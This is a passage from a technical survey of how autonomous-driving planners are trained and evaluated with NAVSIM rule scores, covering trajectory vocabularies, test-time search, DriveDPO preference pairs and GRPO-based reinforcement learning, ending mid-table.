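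A fixed vocabulary may also have no anchor that fits a tight gap. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with GTRS, which won the NAVSIM v2 challenge. One of its scoring networks, GTRS-Dense, trains on 16,384 anchors, with a random half removed from each batch so that the network can't rely on a particular set. When driving, it scores a vocabulary of 8,192 anchors plus 100 new trajectories from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into plausible plans for the scene.

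On navhard, adding the generated trajectories to the full vocabulary raised the score from 39.7 to 40.8. Switching to the smaller vocabulary raised it to 42.0, and removing anchors during training raised it to 43.4. The winning entry combined six networks and scored 49.4, close to PDM-Closed's 51.3 on the version of the benchmark then in use.

Score distillation adds less when the policy is already strong. Zhu and colleagues compared two released versions of GTRS-Dense, one with expert supervision and one with distilled scores. The distilled version had a higher PDM Score (90.3 versus 89.3), but the difference in EPDMS was not statistically significant. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) keeps the rule heads but drops human demonstrations, using a policy head that assigns a probability to each anchor.

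### The cost of scoring a vocabulary

Scoring 8,192 anchors in each of about 103,000 training scenes, as in *DriveDPO*, requires simulating about 844 million plans. At 40 steps per plan, the simulator has to move the car about 34 billion times. For illustration, one processor core would need about ten days if each plan took a millisecond, and 27 years if each took a second.

NAVSIM's simplifications make it practical to simulate this many plans. Its car model needs little computation, and it renders no images. Because the traffic is replayed, the simulator can reuse the positions of other road users for all 8,192 plans in a scene. If they reacted to the car, each plan would need its own traffic simulation. Tyre forces, reactive drivers or rendered images would make the simulation more faithful, but they would add computation to each of the 844 million simulations.

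Methods with a fixed vocabulary of plans can compute the scores once, before training, and reuse them. DrivoR has to compute its scores during training because its candidates change as the network learns. But it has only 64 candidates per scene, so it scores about 66 million plans over ten passes through the data, less than a tenth of the total for the vocabulary.

Denser vocabularies produce better policies. In *SparseDriveV2*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Hydra-MDP with increasing numbers of anchors and measured EPDMS on navtest. The score rose from 85.0 with 1,024 anchors to 86.8 with 8,192 and 87.4 with 16,384. With 32,768, the graphics card ran out of memory.

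Their own policy, SparseDriveV2, avoids the memory limit by splitting each trajectory into a path and a speed profile. Combining 1,024 paths with 256 speed profiles gives 262,144 trajectories. Scoring all of them in every scene would mean simulating 27 billion plans, so the network first selects 20 paths and 20 speed profiles, and only the resulting 400 trajectories get rule scores. For NAVSIM's second version, Sun and colleagues scored half as many trajectories to save time. The policy reached a PDM Score of 92.0.

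This saving limits what the network can learn from the rules. The losses for the separate path and speed scores depend only on distance from the human trajectory, so the rule scores mostly cover plans that already resemble human driving. The network gets few simulated examples of what happens when a plan differs more from the human one.

### The best plan is usually among the candidates

In *DriveSuprim* (AAAI 2026), Yao, Li and colleagues measured how much a policy loses by choosing the wrong candidate. They ranked the candidates by predicted score, then used the true simulated scores to pick the best of the top few. This is called an oracle study because it relies on information the policy can't have on the road.

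| Candidates considered | PDMS of the best one | Progress subscore |
|---|---|---|
| The network's first choice | 91.9 | 86.5 |
| Top 4 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Top 16 | 96.1 | 92.0 |
| Top 256 | 98.7 | 97.1 |
| Human driver, for comparison | 94.8 | 87.5 |

The best of the top 256 plans passes both gates in essentially every scene, so the vocabulary almost always contains a plan that scores highly under the rules. Much of the 6.8-point gap comes from imprecise ranking. Better training can't close all of it, because some outcomes depend on things the sensors don't detect.

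Yao and colleagues give three reasons why the ranking is imprecise. Most anchors are obviously wrong in any given scene, so the network mostly learns to reject those and learns little about how to rank two plausible plans. Turns are also rare, as only 18% of the human trajectories turn by more than 30 degrees. Finally, most safety labels are either 0 or 1, so two nearly identical plans can have opposite labels. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a scene where moving the requested endpoint by 5 centimetres changed the PDM Score from 100 to 0.

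DriveSuprim addresses each of these problems by rescoring the top 256 candidates in a second stage, rotating camera images to create more training examples of turns, and softening the strict 0 or 1 labels. To soften a label, it moves the label toward the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the network, by at most 0.15. If the simulator gives a plan 0 and the copy predicts 0.4, the training target becomes 0.15.

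With the small image network, the second stage raised EPDMS on navtest from 81.4 to 82.4. The rotated images then raised it to 82.7, and the soft labels to 83.1. With a larger network, DriveSuprim reached a PDM Score of 93.5, compared with 89.9 for Hydra-MDP with the same type of image network.

### Searching for a higher predicted score

A trained predictor can also guide a search for plans that aren't among the candidates. Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, do this with a method called TOAD. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and runs each time the policy plans:

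1. Convert the policy's chosen plan into an acceleration and a turning rate for each half-second step.
2. Draw 64 random variations around these values.
3. Turn each variation into a trajectory with the bicycle model and predict its score.
4. Keep the best eight, centre the next round of variations on their average, and match the spread to theirs.
5. After five rounds (100 for policies with a fixed vocabulary), compare the final average with the original plan and return the one with the better prediction.

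During the search, each variation $u$ gets the value

$$J(u) = S(u) - 0.5\,\lVert u - u_{\text{base}}\rVert^2 - 0.05\,C_{\text{comf}}(u)$$

where $S$ is the predicted score, $u_{\text{base}}$ is the original plan and $C_{\text{comf}}$ is a penalty for exceeding the comfort limits. The middle term keeps the search close to the original plan, where predictions are more reliable.

TOAD used DrivoR's predictor to raise DrivoR's score on navhard from 54.6 to 56.3, and the score of a weaker policy, iPad, from 34.7 to 49.8. For DrivoR, the search added only about 2 milliseconds per plan.

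A search for the plan with the highest predicted score tends to pick one whose score the network greatly overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true score of 0.80, and the prediction errors are random with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest prediction will be about 0.96, but that plan's true score is still 0.80. If the errors are larger for unfamiliar plans, the search can move towards plans that are worse than the original.

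Xu and colleagues saw this happen when they searched with predictors trained on fixed vocabularies. Using a GTRS predictor cut DrivoR's score from 54.6 to 24.7, and using SparseDriveV2's cut it to 40.1. Neither predictor had been trained on plans that fell between the trajectories in its vocabulary, and the GTRS version tested had also been trained without randomly removing anchors. Xu and colleagues suggest that DrivoR's predictor holds up better because it was trained on freely generated plans.

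Even DrivoR's predictor has limits. When Xu and colleagues let the search on iPad run beyond five rounds, the true score fell. Removing the term that keeps the search near the original plan lowered the score by 4.1 to 4.5 points. TOAD's plan had a lower true score than the original in 18 to 28% of navtest scenes, depending on the policy, though most of the losses were small. Zhu and colleagues found that maximizing the predicted PDM Score also reduced compliance with the driving direction, which isn't part of that score.

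Rao and colleagues found the same weakness when choosing from a larger list. They took the top 64 candidates from each of six policies and added 960 more. The best available plan then scored 0.2 to 1.5 points higher, but the plan that a single predictor chose scored 1.5 to 1.9 points lower. Adding a second predictor recovered roughly all of that loss.

DriveTTO, a search method, makes its final changes to a plan only when two predictors both predict an improvement. It raised the PDM Score on navtest from 94.9 to 95.5. Of the 198 plans that originally scored zero, it raised 102 above zero on average, but it also reduced 41 other plans to zero. Requiring the predictors to agree is a limited safeguard, since both can wrongly predict that the same harmful change will improve the plan. DriveTTO also took a median of 1.3 seconds per scene, and its closed-loop test paused the simulation until each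 plan was ready.

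## Turning scores into safety preferences

Shang and colleagues train DriveDPO's choice of plan directly instead of using separate score heads. Their policy assigns a probability to each of 8,192 anchors and drives the most probable one.

The policy first trains for 30 passes through the data to match a target distribution that combines resemblance to the human driver with the PDM Score. It then trains for 10 more passes in which it also learns from preference pairs through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from language-model training that raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones.

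### Combining human similarity and the PDM Score

$\text{Sim}(a_i)$ measures how similar an anchor $a_i$ is to the human trajectory. It is proportional to $e^{-d_i}$, where $d_i$ is the Euclidean distance between the two trajectories, each treated as a single list of coordinates. Hydra-MDP's imitation target works similarly but uses the squared distance. If a plan runs one metre to the side of the human path at all eight waypoints, $d_i$ is $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8.

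The target distribution is

$$p(a_i) = \text{Softmax}\big(0.1 \log \text{Sim}(a_i) + 1.0 \log \text{PDMS}(a_i)\big)$$

Softmax exponentiates each value and divides by the total. The exponentials cancel the logarithms, which leaves

$$p(a_i) \;\propto\; \text{Sim}(a_i)^{0.1} \times \text{PDMS}(a_i) \;\propto\; e^{-0.1\, d_i} \times \text{PDMS}(a_i)$$

A plan's target probability is therefore proportional to its PDM Score, and each extra unit of distance from the human trajectory lowers it by about 10%.

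Suppose two unsafe anchors lie close to the human path in the street with the parked van, and a safe one lies further away. The last two columns compare each anchor's relative weight from imitation alone with its weight in the combined target.

| Anchor | Distance $d$ | PDMS | Imitation alone, $e^{-d}$ | Combined, $e^{-0.1d} \times$ PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the van | 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |
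| Swerves late, full progress | 1 | 0.583 | 0.368 | 0.528 |
| Passes with room to spare | 4 | 0.958 | 0.018 | 0.642 |

Under imitation alone, each unsafe anchor gets 20 times the weight of the safe one. In the combined target, the crash gets no weight and the safe anchor gets the most, but it leads the late swerve by only 22%. The swerve would get the most weight if the safe anchor were more than about 5 units further from the human path than the swerve (1.8 metres at every waypoint).

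The logarithm matters most for crashes. If softmax took the raw PDM Scores, a crash would still get 38% of the safe plan's probability at the same distance. The similarity term separates plans with equal scores. For example, a car that stays at rest while the human driver pulls away and covers 16 metres scores 0.583, but its target is about a tenth of the target for a plan with the same score near the human path.

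The policy learns this target by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p(a_i) \log \frac{p(a_i)}{\pi_\theta(a_i)}$, which is zero when the policy's probabilities $\pi_\theta$ match the target. Each anchor's term is weighted by its target probability, so the loss is largest when the policy gives low probability to plans with high targets.

### What each signal contributes

Shang and colleagues tested versions trained on one signal alone and another that kept both signals but predicted scores separately for each anchor. None of these versions uses preference pairs. They report results on navtest.

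| Training signal | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trajectories only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 77.5 | 92.9 | 82.5 |
| Rule scores only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 85.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Both, as separate scores | 97.8 | 96.0 | 81.6 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Both, as one distribution | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |

Training on a single distribution gained 1.5 points over training on separate scores. The gain came from staying on the road and travelling farther, while the collision and time-to-collision subscores hardly changed.

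The policy trained only on rule scores made the most progress, but its collision subscore was equivalent to about 280 more crashes with road users over the 12,146 test scenes than the subscore of the pure imitation policy. Shang and colleagues attribute this to the policy driving aggressively because it ignores human intent.

The shape of the target probably contributes. Without the similarity term, the target is proportional to the PDM Score, in which only progress varies continuously. Among plans that pass every check, the fastest therefore has the highest target, by a small margin. Slightly overestimating the score of a fast plan that fails a check is then enough to rank it first. The similarity term favours plans near the human driver's path, which is known to be safe in NAVSIM's filtered scenes.

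Rule scores alone can still support stable training. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* reports this on navtest and navhard, using a method that learns from the whole vocabulary at once.

### How DriveDPO builds a preference pair

Shang and colleagues added the second stage because the first has to serve two objectives with a single target. They wanted a signal that more specifically discourages plans that look human but are unsafe.

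For each scene, they draw 1,024 trajectories from the policy's current distribution. The preferred trajectory is the one with the highest target probability $p$. They tested three ways of choosing the rejected one:

- **Vanilla selection** takes the sampled trajectory with the lowest target probability.
- **Distance-based selection** takes the trajectory closest to the preferred one, among those with a PDM Score below 0.3.
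- **Imitation-based selection** takes the trajectory closest to the human one, again among those with a PDM Score below 0.3.

Vanilla selection tends to produce easy comparisons. In the van scene, the rejected plan might be a sharp turn into a building. Imitation-based selection would reject the anchor that follows the human path closely but hits the van, which is the mistake an imitation policy is likely to make. Shang and colleagues use imitation-based selection as their default. If all the sampled plans score 0.3 or more, neither of the last two methods can form a pair.

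### The DPO loss, term by term

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed the loss for language models, with people choosing between two answers. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a hidden reward $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $a_w$ to $a_l$ at

$$P(a_w \succ a_l) = \sigma\big(r(a_w) - r(a_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

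Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

The usual next step was to fit a reward model to people's choices, then train the policy to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. The best policy for this objective has a known form, $\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

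$$r(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \beta \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the same for every output in a given context. It cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, so Rafailov and colleagues could substitute the policy's own probabilities for the reward model. For a pair of trajectories, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

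The first logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred trajectory is under the policy being trained than under the reference policy, and the second does the same for the rejected trajectory. Their difference, multiplied by $\beta$, is the margin. The function $\sigma$ converts the margin into the probability of the observed preference, and the loss falls as that probability rises.

DriveDPO uses $\beta = 0.1$. Before the policy changes, both ratios are 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Doubling the preferred trajectory's probability and halving the rejected one's gives a margin of $0.1 \times \log 4 = 0.14$ and lowers the loss only to 0.626. The ratio between the two probabilities would have to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, for $\sigma$ to reach 0.9. Because $\beta$ is so small, the loss keeps pushing the two probabilities apart almost as strongly as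 at the start.

Each preference pair in DriveDPO acts directly on only two of the network's 8,192 raw outputs, because the probabilities come from a softmax over all the anchors and the softmax denominator cancels in $\log \pi_\theta(a_w) - \log \pi_\theta(a_l)$. The other outputs change only because they share the network's weights.

Shang and colleagues penalize the policy for diverging from the reference policy. They also keep the KL loss from the first stage, so the policy still learns from the graded target while it learns from the pairs.

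### Results with preference training

Preference training raised the PDM Score from 88.8 to 90.0 with the default selection method.

| Rejected trajectory | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| Vanilla | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| Distance-based | 98.1 | 98.2 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 89.7 |
| Imitation-based | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 90.0 |

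Shang and colleagues say the two targeted methods add 0.9 and 1.2 points over vanilla selection, but in their table these are the gains over no preference training. The gains over vanilla selection are 0.4 and 0.7 points.

The smaller figures are also better evidence for the choice of pairs. All three versions with preference training had ten extra passes through the data, with the first-stage loss still active. The version without preference training did not, so some of the 1.2 points may come from training for longer. Compared with vanilla selection, the imitation-based method mainly helped the car stay on the road (98.1 against 97.5), and its collision subscore was almost the same.

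On Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, DriveDPO had a driving score of 62.02 and completed 30.62% of routes without an infraction. TCP, the strongest of the four policies it was compared with, had 59.90 and 30.00%. DriveDPO scored lower on comfort than two of the four, with 26.79 against 43.58 for UniAD and 46.01 for VAD. The comparison can't show whether preference pairs help in closed-loop driving, because it has no version of DriveDPO trained without them.

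DriveDPO's score of 90.0 was a leading result in September 2025 for policies with a small image network. By November 2026, *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* reported 95.1 for DriveSTA trained only on NAVSIM's scenes, and 95.6 for a version trained with additional simulated scenes.

### Which plans fall below the threshold

The pairs are the only supervision in this kind of training, and Yang and colleagues call the way they are constructed the central design choice. They warn that improvement may be limited if the pairs don't expose meaningful trade-offs. In DriveDPO, the trade-offs the pairs expose depend on the threshold of 0.3.

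Take a plan that passes both gates and the comfort check but fails the time-to-collision check. Its PDM Score is $(5\,\text{EP} + 2)/12$, which is below 0.3 only if

$$\text{EP} < \frac{12 \times 0.3 - 2}{5} = 0.32$$

The two targeted methods can therefore reject a plan with an unsafe gap only if the plan also makes less than about a third of the possible progress.

| Plan | PDMS | Can be rejected |
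|---|---|---|
| Hits a road user or leaves the road | 0 | Yes |
| Hits a traffic cone, full progress | 0.292 | Yes |
| Unsafe gap, 30% progress | 0.292 | Yes |
| Unsafe gap, 90% progress | 0.542 | No |
| Unsafe gap, full progress | 0.583 | No |

Among plans with an unsafe gap, the threshold can reject slow ones but exempts fast ones, although closing a short gap at speed is generally more dangerous. In a traffic jam, progress defaults to 1, so the threshold exempts all of these plans. A plan that tailgates the car in front therefore can't be rejected if it passes every other check.

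In these cases, only the first-stage loss discourages unsafe gaps, and only mildly. When the late swerve and the safe plan are equally far from the human path, the late swerve's target probability is still 61% of the safe plan's.

The time-to-collision subscore nevertheless rose from 93.6 to 94.8 with imitation-based selection. Fewer crashes would explain at least part of this, since a plan that crashes normally also fails the time-to-collision check. The collision subscore rose by 0.6 points, so avoided crashes could account for half of the 1.2-point rise, or more if some were crashes into cones, which reduce a plan's collision subscore by only half. The network may also generalize from plans that crash to similar plans that narrowly miss.

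If the threshold were raised to 0.58, nearly every plan that fails the time-to-collision check could be rejected. Comfortable plans that pass this check and both gates would still be exempt, because they score at least 0.583.

### How these preferences differ from human ones

A person who compares two plans can notice things that no rule covers. *DriveCritic* (2025), for example, describes scenes where a human driver has good reason to go slowly but the Extended PDM Score is higher for a faster plan. DriveDPO's preferences contain no such judgments, because they follow entirely from the PDM Score and the distance to the human path, both of which the first stage already used. The preference pairs change how strongly the policy learns from particular plans, but they add no new information about which plans are safe.

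With imitation-based selection, the preferred plan never has a lower PDM Score than the rejected one. If the preferred plan scores 0.3 or more, it beats the rejected plan, which always scores below 0.3. If it scores less, the rejected plan is at least as close to the human path, so the preferred plan can have the higher target only if its PDM Score is equal or higher.

Human preferences can also vary, and the Bradley–Terry model uses that variation to measure how strong a preference is. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that comparison data encode the probability that one output beats another. If 70 of 100 people prefer one plan, the Bradley–Terry reward difference is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85. If 95 prefer it, the difference is 2.9. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) likewise treats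 the number of wins in repeated comparisons as random.

NAVSIM always gives the same plan the same score, so the higher-scoring plan would win all 100 comparisons. No finite reward difference produces a probability of exactly 1. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that with such labels, DPO's implied reward difference tends to infinity whatever the value of $\beta$. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that DPO then overfits the pairs and neglects the penalty for leaving the reference policy. DriveDPO's additional KL losses and short second stage therefore matter more than they would with varied human labels.

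In practice, human data often lack this information too. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, which can't show how often people would choose each answer. They also prove that no training method can reliably find the best model from orderings alone, because orderings don't show whether a large improvement in one case outweighs small ones in others. To address this, they collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for the better answer.

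A driving simulator already gives every plan a score, but the DPO loss does not use its value. Suppose the preferred plan scores 0.958. One rejected plan hits the van and scores 0, while another clips a cone and scores 0.292. If training has changed the plans' probabilities by the same factors in both pairs, the loss is the same. The distance to the human path also affects the loss only indirectly, by helping decide which plans go into the pair.

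Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, restore the size of the difference by subtracting an offset from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(a_w) - \hat{r}(a_l) - \Delta\big), \qquad \Delta = \alpha f\big(\text{score}(a_w) - \text{score}(a_l)\big)$$

Here $\hat{r}(a)$ is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$, $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. If $f$ leaves the score difference unchanged and $\alpha = 1$, the offset is 0.958 for the van pair and 0.667 for the cone pair, so the policy has to separate the van pair further. In tests on language models, this version more often achieved the best available balance between high reward and closeness to the reference policy. Amini and colleagues did not test it on driving.

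DriveSTA has an optional ranking loss for training the network that predicts scores. The loss weights each pair of plans by its score gap, so the van pair would get 44% more weight than the cone pair. A gap of 0.005 is enough for a pair to count, so the loss can include plans that are close in quality. The version of DriveSTA that reached 95.1 didn't use this loss, so strong results on NAVSIM don't depend on pairwise training.

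Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticize strict pairs for leaving most candidates unused in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. Their policy, EMPlan, sorts the quarter of its candidates nearest to the human path into desirable, undesirable and intermediate sets. Training raises the probability of each desirable plan and lowers that of each undesirable one, relative to a reference point from the intermediate set. A second loss uses the graded scores of all the candidates. Together, the two losses raised the PDM Score from 88.3 to 89.6, a gain similar to DriveDPO's.

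Using more candidates doesn't by itself solve the problem of unsafe gaps. EMPlan counts a plan as desirable if its combined log score is above −0.6 and undesirable if it is below −1.0. A plan with full progress and an unsafe gap gets $\log(7/12) = -0.54$ from the rules. EMPlan then adds 0.1 times the logarithm of the plan's imitation score, which is higher the more closely the plan resembles human driving. The unsafe plan therefore counts as desirable if its imitation score is above 0.54, and as undesirable only if that score is below 0.01.

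## Using the score as a reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy generates its own plans, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. DriveDPO's preference pairs record only which of two plans is better, while a reward also conveys by how much. Most driving projects begin with a policy trained by imitation and then repeat four steps:

1. The policy samples several trajectories for one recorded scene.
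2. The simulator plays out each trajectory and returns its score, which serves as the reward.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the others from the same scene.
4. It raises the probability of trajectories that did better than average and lowers the probability of the rest.

A rule score can drop from high to zero when a plan moves by a few centimetres, so it has no useful slope for training to follow. Policy-gradient methods don't need one. They use only the reward and the slope of the policy's own log-probability:

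$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a sampled trajectory, $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is its probability, and the advantage $A(\tau)$ is how much its reward exceeds the expected reward. Training makes a trajectory more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The method requires a probability for every sampled plan. A policy with a fixed vocabulary outputs these probabilities directly, but a diffusion model produces a plan by removing noise in many steps. *ReCogDrive* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) treats each noise-removal step as a random draw from a bell curve whose centre the network predicts, then adds up the log-probabilities of the draws. It gives the early, very noisy steps less weight, which raised the final PDM Score from 88.5 to 89.6.

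### How GRPO compares eight plans

Most of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from language-model training. Older methods usually train a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the average of the group instead, as Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. For a group of $G$ sampled plans with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of plan $i$ is

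$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a policy samples eight plans for the street with the parked van. Their mean reward is 0.542 and their standard deviation is 0.383.

| Plan | Number sampled | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with room to spare | 3 | 0.958 | 0.42 | 1.09 |
| Swerves late, full progress | 2 | 0.583 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
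| Misses the van but hits a cone | 1 | 0.292 | −0.25 | −0.65 |
| Hits the van | 2 | 0 | −0.54 | −1.41 |

The late swerve has a small positive advantage because the crashes lower the mean, so this update makes the policy slightly more likely to leave an unsafe gap. If the two plans that hit the van had passed it safely, the mean would be 0.781 and the late swerve's advantage would be −0.81. GRPO therefore discourages near misses only once the policy has mostly stopped crashing.

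If all eight plans hit the van, every reward is 0. The mean and standard deviation are then also 0, so the advantage formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Software normally adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage 0. The policy therefore learns nothing from a scene in which all eight plans fail, or from one in which they all get the same high score.

Large score differences within a group can be rare once a policy drives well. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports that when one model sampled six plans for each navtest scene, their PDM Scores differed by 50 points or more in only 153 scenes (1.26%). The share may be higher during training, which usually adds randomness to the samples. Yang and colleagues describe several ways to get more informative groups, such as sampling plans for each possible manoeuvre or turning groups with only zero rewards into feedback that diagnoses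 the failure.

GRPO also limits how far each update can go, using a rule from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method. With $\rho_i$ as the plan's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, a simplified form of the objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\Big) - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

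If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising a good plan's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit until the policy samples a new group. The last term penalizes distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the one trained by imitation learning.

### Gains on NAVSIM

ReCogDrive combines a vision-language model, which processes images and text, with a diffusion planner. Li and colleagues first train the planner on human trajectories, then fine-tune it for ten passes through the data with the PDM Score as its reward. Fine-tuning raised the score from 86.8 to 89.6. Drivable-area compliance rose from 95.1 to 97.8 and progress from 81.1 to 83.5, but the collision subscore fell from 98.3 to 98.2. One likely reason is that the imitation policy left the road far more often than it crashed, so more of its groups included both trajectories that stayed on the road and trajectories that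 left it.

*DiffusionDriveV2* (Zou, Chen et al., 2025) applies GRPO to DiffusionDrive, a planner that generates 20 plans from 20 anchors, each representing an intention such as turning right or going straight. Imitation learning adjusts only the plan nearest to the human trajectory. Many of the others are left unconstrained, so they can lead to collisions. Reinforcement learning can correct all of them, but comparing a right turn with going straight could teach the policy to abandon the rarer manoeuvre. *DiffusionDriveV2* therefore compares plans only with others from the same anchor. In shorter test runs, this raised the PDM Score from 89.2 to 90.1.

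Separate groups create a new problem, because the least bad plan in a group of crashes gets a positive advantage. Zou and colleagues correct this by replacing the advantage with

$$A_i^{\text{trunc}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if plan } i \text{ collides} \\ \max(0, A_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this rule, the policy still learns to avoid all eight plans in a group when all eight crash. A safe plan that is only slower than the others gets an advantage of 0 instead of a negative one. The rule raised the collision subscore from 97.7 to 98.1 and the time-to-collision subscore from 93.6 to 94.5. It gives no fixed penalty for leaving the road.

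The way a policy explores also affects its score. Adding independent noise to each waypoint produces a jagged path that no car would drive. Zou and colleagues instead stretch or shrink the whole trajectory by one random factor along the road and another across it, which keeps the path smooth. Their policy scored 90.1 with this method, compared with 89.7 with independent noise.

NoRD is a vision-language model that outputs a trajectory as a sequence of short motion segments. Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained it on only 80,000 NAVSIM examples, without the written reasoning that similar models learn from. Their reward was the PDM Score plus smaller rewards for valid format and correct length. Standard GRPO, with eight plans per group, raised the policy's score only from 76.7 to 77.2.

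Rawal and colleagues trace the failure to dividing by the standard deviation. Their policy could already handle easy scenes, where all eight plans scored about the same. In harder scenes, such as sharp turns, some plans succeeded and others scored zero, so the standard deviation was large and dividing by it shrank the advantages. Training kept improving the policy on easy scenes but barely changed it on hard ones.

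For example, in one group of eight plans, seven crash and one scores 0.958. In another, all eight are safe, but one makes 2 percentage points more progress than the rest, which raises its PDM Score by 0.008. The best plan in each group has an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, so GRPO gives driving slightly farther the same weight as avoiding a crash.

Dr. GRPO, a variant developed for language models, leaves out the division. The best plan's advantage is then 0.84 in the first group and 0.007 in the second. With this change, NoRD's score rose from 76.7 to 85.6.

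| System | PDMS before | PDMS after | What the gain includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | 86.8 | 89.6 | Reinforcement learning |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 88.1 | 91.2 | Reinforcement learning and a new network for choosing among plans |
| NoRD, standard GRPO | 76.7 | 77.2 | Reinforcement learning |
| NoRD, Dr. GRPO | 76.7 | 85.6 | Reinforcement learning |

NoRD gained the most but also started lowest, and it still finished below the other two. For DiffusionDriveV2, the effect of reinforcement learning is clearer in the scores of its 20 plans before the final choice among them. The score for the top-ranked plan rose from 93.5 to 94.9, and the score for the top ten rose from 75.3 to 84.4, which makes the final choice easier because there are fewer bad plans.

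Sampling noise can't explain gains of two or three points. *GWMDriveVLA* found that the average PDM Score varied by at most 0.13 across six random seeds. Separately trained policies can differ by more than that, so a gain of 0.4 from using a different kind of noise is weaker evidence of improvement.

Some projects use a reward aimed more directly at collisions. *WorldRFT* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with a collision-aware reward and reports that the collision rate on the nuScenes dataset fell from 0.30% to 0.05%. The system also represents the scene in a new way, so reinforcement learning may account for only part of the reduction.

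### When one violation cancels the whole reward

A gate suits a test because it keeps good progress from making up for a crash. In training, it can also leave partial improvements unrewarded. Suppose one plan leaves the road and hits a car, while another only leaves the road. Both have an Extended PDM Score of 0, so the policy gets no extra reward for avoiding the car.

Girgis and colleagues tested this with a vision-language model of about three billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate human driving on 92,000 NAVSIM scenes, then used another 11,000 for reinforcement learning, with 16 plans in each group. When they used the Extended PDM Score as the reward, the policy got worse on that score.

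Their alternative, Constrained GRPO, treats three gates (collisions, drivable area and driving direction) as separate constraints. Training maximizes the weighted average of progress, time to collision and the other ungated terms, while requiring the policy to pass each gate in at least 99% of cases. Each constraint has a multiplier $\lambda_k$, which sets its weight in the update. The multiplier grows when the policy violates the constraint in more than 1% of cases and shrinks when violations fall below 1%, so that the other goals regain influence.

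The method standardizes each signal within the group before combining them:

$$A_i = \lambda_R Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_{k,i}$$

$Z_{R,i}$ is plan $i$'s reward for the ungated terms, measured in standard deviations from the group mean, and $Z_{k,i}$ is the same for violations of constraint $k$. If all 16 plans leave the road but only half hit something, the policy can still learn to avoid collisions. It gets no signal about staying on the road, because all the plans are equal in that respect.

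If the signals are added before they are standardized, a signal that varies more within the group has more influence than its multiplier implies. In one such run, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the policy continued to favour progress and never reached the 99% target.

Girgis and colleagues evaluated the policies on navhard. The table shows their results converted to a 0-to-100 scale. The three subscores come from the first stage, which uses real scenes. The last two columns give the Extended PDM Score for each stage separately.

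| Training | NC | DAC | EP | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
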